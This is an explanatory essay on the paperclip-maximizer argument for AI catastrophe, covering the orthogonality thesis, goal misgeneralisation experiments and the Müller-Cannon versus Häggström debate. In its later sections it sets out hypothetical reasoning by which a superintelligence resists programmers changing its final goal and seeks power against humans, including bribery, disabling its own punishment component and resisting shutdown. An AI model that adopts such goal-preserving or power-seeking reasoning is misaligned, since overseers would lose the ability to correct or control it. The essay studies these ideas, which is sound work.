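# Superintelligence that pursues goals without human values: is the fear coherent?

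## What is the fear of a machine that pursues goals without caring?

Many arguments that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe involve a superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. In the best-known version, the machine pursues a goal with enormous skill and gives no weight to human life or anything else people value. It harms people because they are in its way or because they live off resources it can use, not out of malice. Critics answer that no such machine could exist, because a mind that intelligent would see that its goal was worthless, or would at least understand what its makers had meant. Whether the critics are right depends on what exactly is being claimed about the machine, and the people who described such a machine made different claims.

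### Terms

A chess program running on a laptop will beat the best human players, but chess is all it can do. A superintelligence would have a comparable lead over humans in nearly everything, from physics to persuasion.

An agent is anything that perceives and acts. Its final goals are those it pursues for their own sake, and its instrumental goals are those it pursues because they help it reach a final goal. Someone who loves swimming may set an alarm for six to get to the pool before work. Swimming is the final goal and getting up at six is instrumental, so if the pool closes, the swimmer no longer has a reason to set the alarm.

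An assigned goal is the goal people give a system. The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of someone typing an address into a self-driving car in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019).

A system is misaligned when it has goals, or behaves in ways, that the people responsible for it did not intend and would not want. Ariel Conn (2016) gives an example in *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with AI risk. A robot vacuum cleaner that runs into a kitten's mess on the carpet will smear it all over the living room. The vacuum cleaner follows a procedure and has no goal, so only its behaviour is misaligned. A cleverer robot might have a goal too. If its owner asked for a high-protein dinner and there was no meat in the house, it might cook the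 cat.

### From Wiener to the paperclip maximizer

The mathematician Norbert Wiener gave an early form of the warning in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He argued that more can come out of a machine than people put into it. Checkers programs, for example, already adjusted their strategy from the record of past games, and after ten to twenty hours of play they could beat their programmers.

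Wiener then imagined a learning machine that decides when to push the button in a push-button war. Nobody could train it on real wars, so it would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might well find a policy that won on points but destroyed the nation. His peacetime example is a bottle factory that runs at maximum output and bankrupts its owner by making bottles he can't sell. He also retold W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a father wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death.

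In these cases, people convey their purpose incompletely, and the machine acts too fast for them to notice and step in. Wiener wrote that, under those conditions, people need to be certain that what they have built into the machine is "the purpose which we really desire" and not a colourful imitation of it. The same article contains a different fear, that a very intelligent machine would make a poor slave and end up dominating its master. The bottle factory has the opposite fault, because it does exactly what its owner told it to do.

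Later writers usually make the point with King Midas, who does not appear in Wiener's article. In the Greek myth, Midas wishes that everything he touches would turn to gold, gets exactly that, and loses his food, drink and family. Russell told Conn that a robot that brilliantly pursues the wrong objective, and destroys mankind as a result, is "the old King Midas problem". Walsh and Osborne (2026) apply the comparison to badly thought-out prompts given to advanced AI in *AI's 'King Midas' problem*.

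In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) wrote that it seems perfectly possible for a superintelligence to have the sole goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and to resist with all its might any attempt to change that goal. This example, known as the paperclip maximizer, uses a goal that hardly anyone could care about to illustrate the general claim that artificial minds need not have humanlike motives. By the same reasoning, a superintelligence could serve humanity with no desire to free itself, even though humans are rarely willing slaves.

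Later in the paper, Bostrom describes how the paperclip goal might come about through a big mistake by well-meaning programmers designing the goal system. The machine would then start turning first the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. A subtler mistake could produce a world that looks desirable in advance but turns out to have lost something essential to human flourishing. Bostrom still ends the paper by recommending that people build superintelligence, with great care, as soon as possible, partly because it could help with other dangers such as weapons based on nanotechnology.

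### The standard model

Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, traces the danger of such machines to the definition of intelligence that AI researchers adopted in the 1940s and 1950s. By that definition, a machine is intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to achieve its objectives. People supply the objective, and the machine pursues it. Russell calls this the standard model and finds the same pattern in economics, statistics and control theory.

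A route planner is a simple case: given a destination and a cost for each stretch of road, it finds the cheapest way there. Reinforcement learning, a technique that trains systems by reward, is a more general one. Designers write a reward function, the rule that scores the system's behaviour during training. The algorithm then looks for a policy, a way of choosing actions, that makes the quantity

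$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t\Big]$$

as large as possible. Here $r_t$ is the score at step $t$, the discount factor $\gamma$ (between 0 and 1) makes later scores count for less, and $\mathbb{E}$ takes the average over the ways things might turn out.

In the formula, "not caring" about something means precisely that $r_t$ leaves it out, which gives it a weight of zero. If the designers of the dinner robot score it on protein and forget the cat, then cooking the cat subtracts nothing from the total. A perfect optimiser will do it for the smallest gain in protein, even if it has no dislike of cats.

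Russell argues that a catastrophe requires only a highly competent machine and people who cannot state their preferences completely and correctly. People can do this for a board game, because the rules define winning. He sees very little chance of their doing it outside the laboratory, and he thinks the standard model of AI, in which people give machines fixed objectives, makes a loss of control almost inevitable. He wants to replace it with machines that start out uncertain about what people want and learn it from human behaviour.

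### Three meanings of "soulless"

Calling the paperclip maximizer soulless can mean at least three things: that it has no subjective experience, that it has no values compatible with ours, or that it can't question its goal. These don't always occur together, and a contract killer is dangerous even though he has feelings and can ask himself whether to give up the work. Nor is the inability to question a goal always dangerous, since a harmless thermostat can't wonder whether 20 degrees is worth maintaining.

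The argument for catastrophe requires only that a superintelligence lack compatible values. Bostrom mentions its inner conscious life "if it has one", but his argument does not depend on whether it does. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a review for philosophers, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) note that the arguments for catastrophe do not assume that AI systems will become conscious or have humanlike beliefs and desires. The arguments depend instead on how good the systems are at tasks that help in gaining power.

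The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence, uses the chess program Stockfish to show how a machine can pursue goals without caring. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) counts a system as goal-oriented if it persistently changes the world in ways that yield a specific long-term outcome. Stockfish does this on a chessboard. If an opponent blocks its plan, it finds another, and appeals to mercy or fairness have no effect on its play. It can win whether or not it has goals in any richer sense. Giving a machine experiences would not obviously make it safer. A paperclip maximizer that felt pleasure at every paperclip would be just as dangerous as one that felt nothing.

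The original paperclip paper allows that a machine could be better at ethics than people are and still pursue the goal of making paperclips. Bostrom says a superintelligence would answer moral questions more accurately than humans, to the extent that reasoning and evidence can answer them. He proposes asking it how people would judge an outcome if they had thought about it for a very long time, with better memories and more intelligence, or what they had really intended by a clumsy request. He sees no conflict between this ability and the paperclip goal, because he thinks skill at moral reasoning is separate from the choice of a top goal, which the designers have to settle.

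The argument allows for a machine that questions its goal, but it assumes the machine will still keep that goal. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon dispute this assumption. According to Bales and colleagues, Müller and Cannon think a system with general intelligence would seek rational and ethical coherence, and so might not keep the goal it started with.

### A badly worded goal, and a goal that nobody assigned

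Wiener's factory owner, Midas and Bostrom's programmers all specify the wrong thing and get it. Russell says the dangerous objectives will be ones "that we ourselves have inserted". This is the older worry, and it assumes that people know how to insert an objective.

The newer worry is that developers have no way to choose a machine's goal. They do not write a goal into a modern AI system. They run an algorithm that repeatedly adjusts a neural network, a very large web of numerical connections, until its behaviour scores well. Whatever goal the network ends up with, if it has one, is a by-product of this process. MIRI calls choosing the right goal, which Midas failed to do, "outer alignment", and getting any particular goal into the machine "inner alignment". It considers inner alignment the more fundamental problem.

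MIRI's main illustration is evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever spread an organism's genes, but it produced people who want other things, such as sweet and fatty food, rather than people whose goal is to spread their genes. Those tastes led people to nutritious food until people invented junk food. This is an analogy, and MIRI concedes that deep learning (the training of large neural networks) is much less random than natural selection.

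Two small experiments that Bales and colleagues describe give more direct evidence and show the difference between the worries. In one, designers wanted a system to win a boat-racing video game and rewarded it for in-game points. It learned to steer in circles, collecting points endlessly. The designers had rewarded the wrong thing, so this is another case of the Midas problem. In the other, researchers trained a system to collect virtual apples and avoid attacks by monsters. It sensibly learned to pick up shields, but it kept doing so after they moved it to a place with no monsters. The reward was fine, but "collect shields" and "stay safe" had required the same behaviour during training, and the system learned the wrong goal. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, which means that a system learns a goal that fits the training situations but differs from the intended one in new situations.

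The experiments show that both kinds of error happen in practice. Neither system put anyone in danger, and seeking shields is very different from planning to remake the planet.

The paperclip story can illustrate either worry. In Bostrom's version, the programmers botch the goal system. In other versions, they ask for something else entirely, and the machine comes out of training with a goal that looks random from any human point of view. The objection that a superintelligence would understand its instructions is a reply to Bostrom's version, but it is much weaker against the others because the instructions were never the machine's goal.

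### The argument, step by step

Bostrom, Russell, MIRI and Bales and colleagues each arrange the argument differently. Put together, it runs roughly as follows.

1. People can build a superintelligence, and they will put it to use even if doing so is risky.
2. It will pursue goals, in the sense that it keeps steering the world towards some outcome and changes its plans when it meets an obstacle.
3. Great intelligence does not by itself bring goals compatible with human values. (This rests on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any degree of intelligence could go together with almost any final goal.)
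4. The methods people use are likely to leave the machine with a final goal that is incompatible with human values, because they assign it the wrong goal or because training produces a goal they did not assign.
5. The machine will keep this goal and resist attempts to change it.
6. Pursuing the goal will bring it into conflict with people. (This rests on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same instrumental goals, such as survival and resources.)
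7. The machine will win the conflict.

Building a superintelligence is therefore likely to end in catastrophe. The probability depends on how much confidence each step deserves, and estimates differ enormously. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction above 90 per cent unless governments respond aggressively and soon. Bales and colleagues advise readers to treat the arguments as meant to show plausibility rather than provide proof.

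Even if the argument above is wrong, superintelligence might be dangerous for other reasons. In *ASI existential risk*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) argues that the fundamental danger is the raw power superintelligence would confer, whether or not a machine ever escapes control.

### Four tests of coherence

Someone who calls this picture incoherent could be denying any of several steps, so it helps to ask four separate questions about it.

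One test of coherence is whether the fear is free of contradiction. "Married bachelor" fails this test, and some critics think "superintelligent paperclip maximizer" does too. The test applies to steps 2 and 3. It is easy to pass, because a single conceivable machine is enough, however unlikely anyone is to build it.

A superintelligence with a trivial goal might be logically possible but unstable, like a pencil standing on its point. It might abandon the goal after reflecting on it, in which case step 5 fails.

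Step 4 depends on whether real training could produce such a machine. So does step 2, since training might yield systems with no lasting goals at all. In an objection that Bales and colleagues discuss, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel argues that human intentions, training materials and technical limits will all constrain the goals of future systems. The orthogonality thesis could therefore be true of possible minds in general but irrelevant to the ones people make.

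According to steps 6 and 7, a superintelligence would do great harm in pursuing almost any goal. But one whose final goal was to do nothing would have little use for money, factories or power, so it could be as indifferent to human beings as the paperclip maximizer without hurting any of them.

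## Is it a contradiction to imagine great intelligence serving a trivial goal?

A superintelligent paperclip maximizer would be a contradiction if great intelligence ruled out the goal of making paperclips. Bostrom argues in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that it does not. He calls this the orthogonality thesis, and describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary".

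Bostrom imagines intelligence and final goals as orthogonal axes, at right angles like those of a graph, with each point representing a logically possible agent. In principle, an agent could combine more or less any level of intelligence with more or less any final goal.

The "more or less" allows for exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a very complicated goal, and a mind that could modify itself and urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Stuart Armstrong defends the thesis at length in *General Purpose Intelligence*, written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, but says that the thesis, "taken literally, is false". An agent might want to prove a mathematical statement chosen so that a more intelligent version of itself could never prove it. Another might have a goal so complicated that writing it down would take five planets' worth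 of material. Armstrong therefore argues only that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal that is of manageable complexity and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence, and making paperclips meets both conditions.

Whether an agent can combine great intelligence with a given goal may also depend on its environment. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) distinguishes a strong thesis, that almost any pairing of intelligence and goal is possible in any environment, from a weak one, that each such pairing is possible in some environment. The paper's counterexamples affect only the strong thesis, and the weak one is enough to answer a charge of contradiction.

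### Instrumental intelligence

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". This instrumental sense covers finding the means to an end but not judging whether the end is worth having. He chose it because he wanted to predict what powerful systems would do, and a system can do a great deal without meeting some philosopher's standard of reasonableness.

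Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit to show that a person can be unreasonable without being unintelligent. Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to whatever will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday, although when Tuesday comes he minds the agony as much as anyone would. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because even if Parfit was right, the man could be a superb planner, able for instance to compare every dentist in town and get the best price for a Tuesday appointment without anaesthetic.

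The man does have a practical problem. Every Tuesday he will want to cancel the appointment, so on Monday he has to plan how to stop himself. A paperclip maximizer has no such conflict, because it wants paperclips every day.

Skill at reaching goals, which is how Bostrom defines intelligence, doesn't determine which goals a mind has. But a goal could still interfere with that skill, so the thesis isn't trivially true. Perhaps a mind could keep wanting paperclips only if a blind spot kept it from noticing how pointless they are, and perhaps the blind spot would also make it a worse planner. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, includes a strong form of the thesis that excludes this possibility. In that form, an agent needs no special defect to pursue a goal for its own sake, and its only difficulty is working out how to reach the goal.

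The entry supports this with a thought experiment. Suppose aliens offered humanity a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble working out how to make a lot of them. They would do the necessary science and keep growing food. A mind that simply wanted paperclips could ask the same question, "How many paperclips would this plan produce?", and get the same answer. So there seems to be no reason for it to plan any worse than the people the aliens were paying.

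The alien example is a better defence than the common appeal to the number of possible minds. On that argument, if describing a mind takes a million bits, there are $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible descriptions, and surely one of them fits a brilliant paperclip maximizer. The same reasoning would give us a brilliant mind that believes 2 + 2 = 5. Such a mind may well exist among the possibilities, but its false belief would keep causing errors in its engineering. The alien example gives a reason to think that wanting paperclips is different, since the want does not distort any factual belief that the planner needs.

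Even if a superintelligence could have a trivial goal, it might not keep it. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, commented on Arbital's entry on the orthogonality thesis that 99 per cent confidence in the thesis was far too high if it covers minds of the highest possible efficiency. He thought it plausible that only some goals can remain stable in very powerful systems. But he expected human values to be less likely to remain stable than a goal like making paperclips, so superintelligence could be more dangerous if the thesis is false.

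### If Hume was wrong

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume held that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. Someone who believes there is water in a glass will drink it only if they also want water. If Hume was right, a superintelligence could learn every truth about what is good without gaining any new motive from them. This would support Bostrom's thesis, but many philosophers reject Hume's view, so Bostrom gives three ways the thesis could be true without it.

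A belief that something is bad could motivate an agent to avoid it, but a stronger desire could outweigh that motivation. A smoker may believe that smoking is bad, feel a pull to stop because of that belief, and still light another cigarette. In the same way, a machine could feel some pull from its moral beliefs but always have a stronger desire for paperclips.

Alternatively, a machine with great intelligence in Bostrom's narrow sense might never form the beliefs that motivate, perhaps because they require some further faculty. This fits awkwardly with his earlier view that a superintelligence would be better than people at answering moral questions. To hold both views, he would need to say that a machine can give the right answers without fully grasping them in the way that moves people to act.

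Bostrom suggests that an extremely intelligent machine might also have nothing that corresponds to human beliefs and desires. A chess engine, for example, searches through moves and picks the one with the highest score, but it has no beliefs about chess that could produce a desire. Hume's question about whether beliefs can motivate would not apply to such a machine.

The thesis needs only one of these to work, and the smoker is the hardest to dismiss. Many philosophers who think moral beliefs can motivate also accept that people sometimes act against them. To rule out the paperclip maximizer on these grounds, a critic would have to show that moral motives always override other motives in a sufficiently intelligent mind. This is a much stronger claim than denying Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot motivate.

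### What a denier must accept

Armstrong asks what else someone must believe to deny the thesis, rather than trying to settle the argument about Hume. He starts with AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that maximises reward. AIXI works with any reward signal, so a version that maximises paperclips is no harder to write down than any other.

No computer could run AIXI, so Armstrong adds a step. He imagines giving an agent like AIXI the goal of making paperclips and asking it to design a machine that could exist in the real world and would best serve that goal. If it succeeds, that machine is a highly intelligent paperclip maximizer that could physically exist.

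Someone who denies the thesis must therefore say that for some goal G, none of the following could happen:

- A being with unlimited intelligence and time, which itself has goal G, designs an efficient real-world machine to pursue G.
- A human society does the same, with a strong motive, huge resources and a million years to work in.
- A rich human society that badly wants G achieves G itself.
- Some course of training by reward, or some set of evolutionary pressures, produces a highly capable agent with goal G.

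Armstrong finds these denials extraordinary, especially the one about a society pursuing G. People have put great ingenuity into stranger projects than making paperclips. A critic can answer that people who make paperclips for pay, or at gunpoint, don't have paperclips as their final goal. Armstrong responds by describing a machine in which a simple component plays the gunman, measuring progress towards G and punishing the rest of the system when it falls short. The machine as a whole pursues G, even if its larger part would prefer something else. This works best for machines of about human intelligence, since a much more intelligent system might find a way to disable the component that punishes it.

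He has a neater construction for superintelligence. His Oracle is a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the world, including what would happen if someone took a certain action. He connects it to a second system, of ordinary human intelligence, whose goal is to make paperclips. The second system queries the Oracle about the result of each available action and chooses the one that yields the most paperclips. Together they form a superintelligent paperclip maximizer. So anyone who thinks this combination is impossible has to think that people cannot build an Oracle, or that the Oracle would refuse to answer.

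Armstrong's arguments are strongest against what he calls convergence, the view that all superintelligences people design would end up with one of a small set of goals. For convergence to hold, designers who wanted some other goal would have to fail every time, even if they saw it coming. But a critic needs only a weaker claim, which Armstrong calls incompleteness, that there are large categories of goals no superintelligence designed by people could have. He accepts that his arguments have less force against this claim, and that they do not prove the thesis for machines people could build.

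### Müller and Cannon's objection

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the thesis for instrumental intelligence. They object to its place in the argument for existential risk (the risk that humanity dies out), which they reconstruct like this:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people could not control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
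3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

The first premise is plausible, they say, because a superintelligence exceeds people in virtually all domains. Its intelligence is general, covering the whole range of human cognitive abilities and more, including the ability to think about which goals to have. The second premise is plausible because intelligence in Bostrom's sense is only instrumental. An argument that switches between two senses of a word is invalid, as when someone infers that a good burglar must be a good person.

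Treating instrumental intelligence as one part of general intelligence doesn't help either. The thesis would then be true of that part, but the machine that escapes human control would also have the other parts.

The obvious repair is to use "intelligence" in the same sense in both premises, say general intelligence. But people brought up to count grains of sand could think about whether this was a good way to spend their lives, and stop. A superintelligence that exceeds people in virtually everything would seem able to do the same. Müller and Cannon consider four reasons it might not: it could not reflect on its goals, it could but would not, it would reflect but never revise them, or it would revise them but not act on the revision. They reject all four because people do sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly.

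Suppose instead that both premises are about instrumental intelligence. Machines already play Go far better than any human, and they endanger nobody, because they deal only with the board. To become dangerous, a Go program would have to take into account how events off the board affect its chances of winning. Müller and Cannon call this moving to a wider frame and consider it a mark of general intelligence. They compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who keeps reconsidering what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war.

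Müller and Cannon then imagine "AlphaGo+++", a vastly improved version of the Go program AlphaGo. In the usual story of catastrophe, it could work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent, and that it should kill all humans to improve its chances. Yet it supposedly could not think that winning by superior play is more honourable than winning by bribery, or that some things matter more than Go. Müller and Cannon think the line between these two groups of thoughts is arbitrary, and that a machine able to think about bank robbery and human extinction ought to be able to consider whether winning at Go is worth it.

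### Häggström's reply

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, goes through the four answers and gives each a different treatment:

- **It could not reflect.** He rejects this, because a superintelligence can by definition do whatever thinking people can do.
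- **It would not reflect.** He leaves this open. It would certainly think about its instrumental goals, but how often it thought about its final goal might depend on its design.
- **It would never revise its goal.** He accepts this with exceptions. The machine would judge any new goal by the one it already had, so it would rarely find a reason to switch.
- **It would revise its goal but not act on the new one.** He rejects this too, because in AI research a system's goal simply is what it acts to achieve.

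The philosopher Leonard Dung makes a similar distinction between ability and motive in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024). Dung argues that a machine that wants only paperclips can reconsider its goal and might write excellent ethics papers, but that none of this gives it a motive to want anything else.

Häggström also questions whether there is a further kind of intelligence, beyond the kind that serves goals. He can't think of any aspect of intelligence, including ethical reasoning, that wouldn't serve some goal. For instance, a paperclip maximizer could use its understanding of ethics to negotiate with people.

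He points out that "accessible" is ambiguous when applied to the thoughts that the Go machine supposedly can't have. It might mean that the machine can consider whether a claim is true. In that sense, every thought on Müller and Cannon's list is accessible to a superintelligence. Or it might mean that the machine can come to believe the claim, and greater intelligence doesn't always help with that. For example, the more intelligent a mind is, the less likely it is to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese.

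One of the supposedly inaccessible thoughts is that killing all humans has negative utility, everything else being equal. Häggström says that for a machine whose only goal is to win at Go, utility means games won. If the number of games won stays equal too, killing all humans has zero utility. The claim is therefore false by the machine's own measure, and a superintelligence with that goal would be right not to believe it.

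### Does the reply beg the question?

Müller and Cannon's claim is false if utility means games won, but they could object that they never meant that. Häggström considers another reading, on which killing all humans would reduce the world's total of pleasure minus suffering. A superintelligence could easily work out whether that was true, but it would have no more reason to care than a human Go player has to care how many vowels are in the opponent's name.

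Müller and Cannon need a reading on which the claim is objectively true and moves any mind that understands it. Häggström doubts that there are moral truths of this kind, but he agrees that they would defeat much of his argument. He also admits that his own defence has "a bit of circularity". The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors had asked him why a paperclip maximizer couldn't see that preserving ecosystems was a better goal and switch to it. Häggström answered that a machine that switched would never have had the goal of simply maximising paperclips. By that standard no machine could be a counterexample, because any goal it gave up on reflection would not count as its final goal.

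This is a real weakness. Someone defending the paperclip maximizer against a charge of contradiction may describe it however they like, but describing a thing does not show that it is possible, as the example of a round square shows. Independent support has to come from constructions like Armstrong's. AIXI's reward signal is part of its definition, and the agent cannot revise it. Müller and Cannon make the same point, and they grant that a superintelligent agent with only instrumental abilities is possible. They still dispute whether such an agent could ever operate in the world rather than only in a game like Go.

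Müller and Cannon's list of thoughts helps their argument less than they suppose. The thoughts that the machine can't win if someone turns it off and that a bribe would work are both predictions about what leads to winning. The thought that some things matter more than Go compares winning with something else. A machine can follow chains of cause and effect as far as they go, through banks, power stations and human psychology, without ever making that comparison. So the line between the two kinds of thought isn't arbitrary, although Müller and Cannon draw it in slightly the wrong place. They list as inaccessible the thought that world domination would involve suppressing others and might make them suffer, but a machine planning to dominate the world would need that thought to foresee resistance.

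The general in their own example is also a counterexample. She repeatedly broadens what she considers, but always to win the war. She may also be able to ask whether the war is just, but she can command well without asking.

Müller and Cannon could still point out that people have both abilities. Anyone who can plan a war can also wonder whether to fight it. Perhaps machines that were enough like people would have both too. That would be a reason to think a superintelligent paperclip maximizer unlikely, but not contradictory. Müller and Cannon also allow that highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant damage, perhaps even on a catastrophic scale, if people designed or used it badly. This may be the danger that people who worry about paperclip maximizers have in mind.

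### From possible to likely

Let $I$ be a system's level of intelligence and $G$ its final goal. According to the orthogonality thesis, for nearly every pair of values $i$ and $g$ there is a possible agent with $I = i$ and $G = g$. It is a much stronger claim that, among the systems people actually build,

$$P(G = g \mid I = i) = P(G = g),$$

so that learning how intelligent a system is tells you nothing about its goal. There could be a jockey seven feet tall, but height and being a jockey are not independent.

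Even if intelligence and goals were independent, that would not make a dangerous goal likely. If developers could reliably give all their systems harmless goals, the superintelligent ones would have harmless goals too. The conclusion that a superintelligence will probably have a terrible goal needs a further premise about where goals come from. Developers don't draw goals at random, as Goertzel's objection implies, although some people imagine a random draw from the enormous space of possible goals, very few of which are compatible with human life. How far developers can steer a system's goals is an empirical question.

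Critics say that people who warn of catastrophe defend only the possibility of great intelligence serving a trivial goal when challenged, but otherwise talk as if they had shown it was likely. This is unfair to what Bostrom and Armstrong officially claim. In a footnote, Bostrom limits the orthogonality thesis to logical possibility and denies that it makes any particular goal easy to instil. Armstrong sees its main use to designers as a warning that intelligence does not guarantee good goals. But the language does encourage readers to confuse possibility with likelihood. Statisticians use "orthogonal" to mean uncorrelated, and Armstrong moves from saying that agents with almost any goal "can exist" to saying that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on goals, which is easy to read as a statement about probability.

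The same ambiguity affects the use of human examples. Armstrong opens with scientists whose morals ranged from the humane Darwin to the vindictive Newton, and he includes Philipp Lenard, a Nobel prizewinner and committed Nazi. In a summary of his paper, Dung reports the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists supported the Nazis. This is weak evidence of moral insight, since the regime drove many of them out because they were Jewish. Even if Aaronson is right that intelligence and decency tend to go together in people, Lenard's example shows that a highly intelligent person can lack decency, though not that this happens often.

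Better arguments for a link appeal to how minds develop. The philosopher Peter Railton, quoted by Dung, suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to ethical considerations may depend on each other. If so, developers could not easily remove a system's ethical responsiveness without damaging its other abilities. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) similarly argues from biology that what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so the intelligence that evolved on Earth was never separate from values. Neither argument refutes the thesis, because it covers machines that didn't evolve and may never be built. An intelligence shaped by its own needs also might not care about the needs of others.

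Dung says a real refutation would have to show that having certain final goals is a precondition for having, or learning, certain abilities. Reinforcement learning provides some evidence against this, because developers can train a system to do well by more or less any reward function, including one as simple as the score in a video game. Dung accepts that this evidence may not extend to a superintelligence. Perhaps only a narrow range of reward functions can produce a system that handles a wide range of complicated real-world tasks, in which case great ability would put some limits on a system's goals.

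The thesis therefore contributes rather little to an argument for catastrophe, although the argument needs it. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) rightly treats the thesis as only one premise among several. Häggström points out that any probability above zero is a risk, so someone who is unsure whether the argument works should still conclude that there is a risk. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next hundred years at around 10 per cent, but he could not have derived that number from the thesis.

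It is also not enough to show that superintelligent systems will probably be misaligned to some degree. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives the example of a system that values people drinking green tea slightly too much. That system is misaligned, but nobody would expect it to destroy humanity. A catastrophe would require a system that gave far too little weight to people losing control of their future, or that valued something else enough to outweigh that loss. Thorstad argues that known failures of training are far less severe than this. In one experiment, an agent trained to open chests with keys came to value the keys themselves, and when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests.

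## Would a superintelligence question its goal and give it up?

A superintelligence built to want only paperclips might later reconsider that goal and give it up, as people sometimes give up careers or religions. If reflection reliably had that effect, step 5 of the argument for catastrophe would fail, because the machine would not keep its goal. Häggström replied to Müller and Cannon that a machine would judge any new goal by the one it already had. That would give it an instrumental reason to prevent changes to its present final goals, a motive Bostrom calls goal-content integrity.

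### Scoring a change of goal

Häggström imagines that something has prompted a paperclip maximizer to wonder whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. To decide, it needs a standard for comparing goals. It hasn't changed its goal yet, so its only standard is the number of paperclips. It therefore asks which goal would lead to more paperclips if it had that goal from now on.

Suppose the machine expects to make $10^{20}$ paperclips if it keeps its goal of making them. If it switches to preserving ecosystems, its future self will close the mines and factories, leaving perhaps $10^{4}$ paperclips. Switching would be much better for ecosystems, but the machine judges the choice by the number of paperclips, so it keeps its goal.

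More generally, let $U_g$ measure how well things turn out by the standard of goal $g$. An agent with goal $g$ will prefer to keep it rather than adopt goal $h$ whenever

$$\mathbb{E}[U_g \mid \text{it pursues } g] > \mathbb{E}[U_g \mid \text{it pursues } h].$$

Both sides of the inequality use $U_g$. The inequality usually holds, because an agent trying to make paperclips will usually make more of them than an agent trying to do something else. But it isn't true by definition, so there can be exceptions.

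People sometimes reason this way too. Most parents would refuse a pill that made them stop loving their children and take up stamp collecting, even if they knew they would be perfectly happy afterwards.

The argument applies only to final goals. Bostrom expects an intelligent agent to change its instrumental goals all the time as it learns more, so a paperclip maximizer would switch from steel to aluminium if aluminium worked better. It would resist programmers who tried to change its final goal, because it would expect the change to result in fewer paperclips. A machine that valued human welfare would have the same kind of reason to protect its goal.

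Bostrom considers an AI's motive to keep its goal more fundamental, in a sense, than its motive to survive. Software can copy itself, so a paperclip maximizer would lose little if someone destroyed one copy while another kept pursuing the same goal. It would lose far more if it survived with a different goal.

### When switching produces more paperclips

Häggström also describes a case in which the same reasoning leads to the opposite choice. A stronger machine, whose goal is to preserve ecosystems, kidnaps the paperclip maximizer and orders it to adopt that goal. If the captive refuses, the stronger machine will smash it and destroy every paperclip it finds. If the captive obeys, the stronger machine will build and maintain a heap of $10^{17}$ paperclips, as big as the Swedish mountain Kebnekaise, and the two machines will preserve ecosystems everywhere else.

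With the invented figures from above for a machine that nobody threatens, the scores are:

| Situation | Paperclips if it keeps its goal | Paperclips if it switches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody threatens it | $10^{20}$ | $10^{4}$ |
| It faces the ultimatum | close to 0 | $10^{17}$ |

The machine obeys and rewrites its goal. It can't get away with pretending, because its captor can read its source code.

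This result depends on what counts as a rational response to a threat. Häggström says it holds under causal decision theory, which recommends the act with the best effects, and under evidential decision theory, which recommends the act that would be the best news. It seems to fail under functional decision theory, which is newer and disputed. On that theory, an agent chooses as if it were deciding what its decision procedure does wherever anyone runs or predicts it. If blackmailers can see that a machine never gives in, they have nothing to gain by threatening it.

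The machine in the story gives up its goal because it expects that doing so will produce more paperclips. Nothing persuades it that ecosystems matter more, so this isn't the change of heart that critics have in mind.

Bostrom lists four kinds of situation in which an agent may deliberately change its final goals. First, if nobody trusts an agent to keep its side of a bargain, it may adopt keeping its promises as a final goal and let others check that it has. Second, others may care what its goals are, which may give it a reason to change them. Third, an agent may have a final goal about its own goals, such as being motivated by compassion. Fourth, storing a complicated goal takes resources, so an agent may delete a part that will almost certainly never affect a decision.

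He adds two borderline cases in footnotes. An agent whose picture of the world changes may have to translate its goal into new terms. An agent that follows evidential decision theory might become altruistic towards similar agents elsewhere in the universe, because that would be evidence that they had done the same. It could get the same result without changing its goal, by always acting as if it were altruistic.

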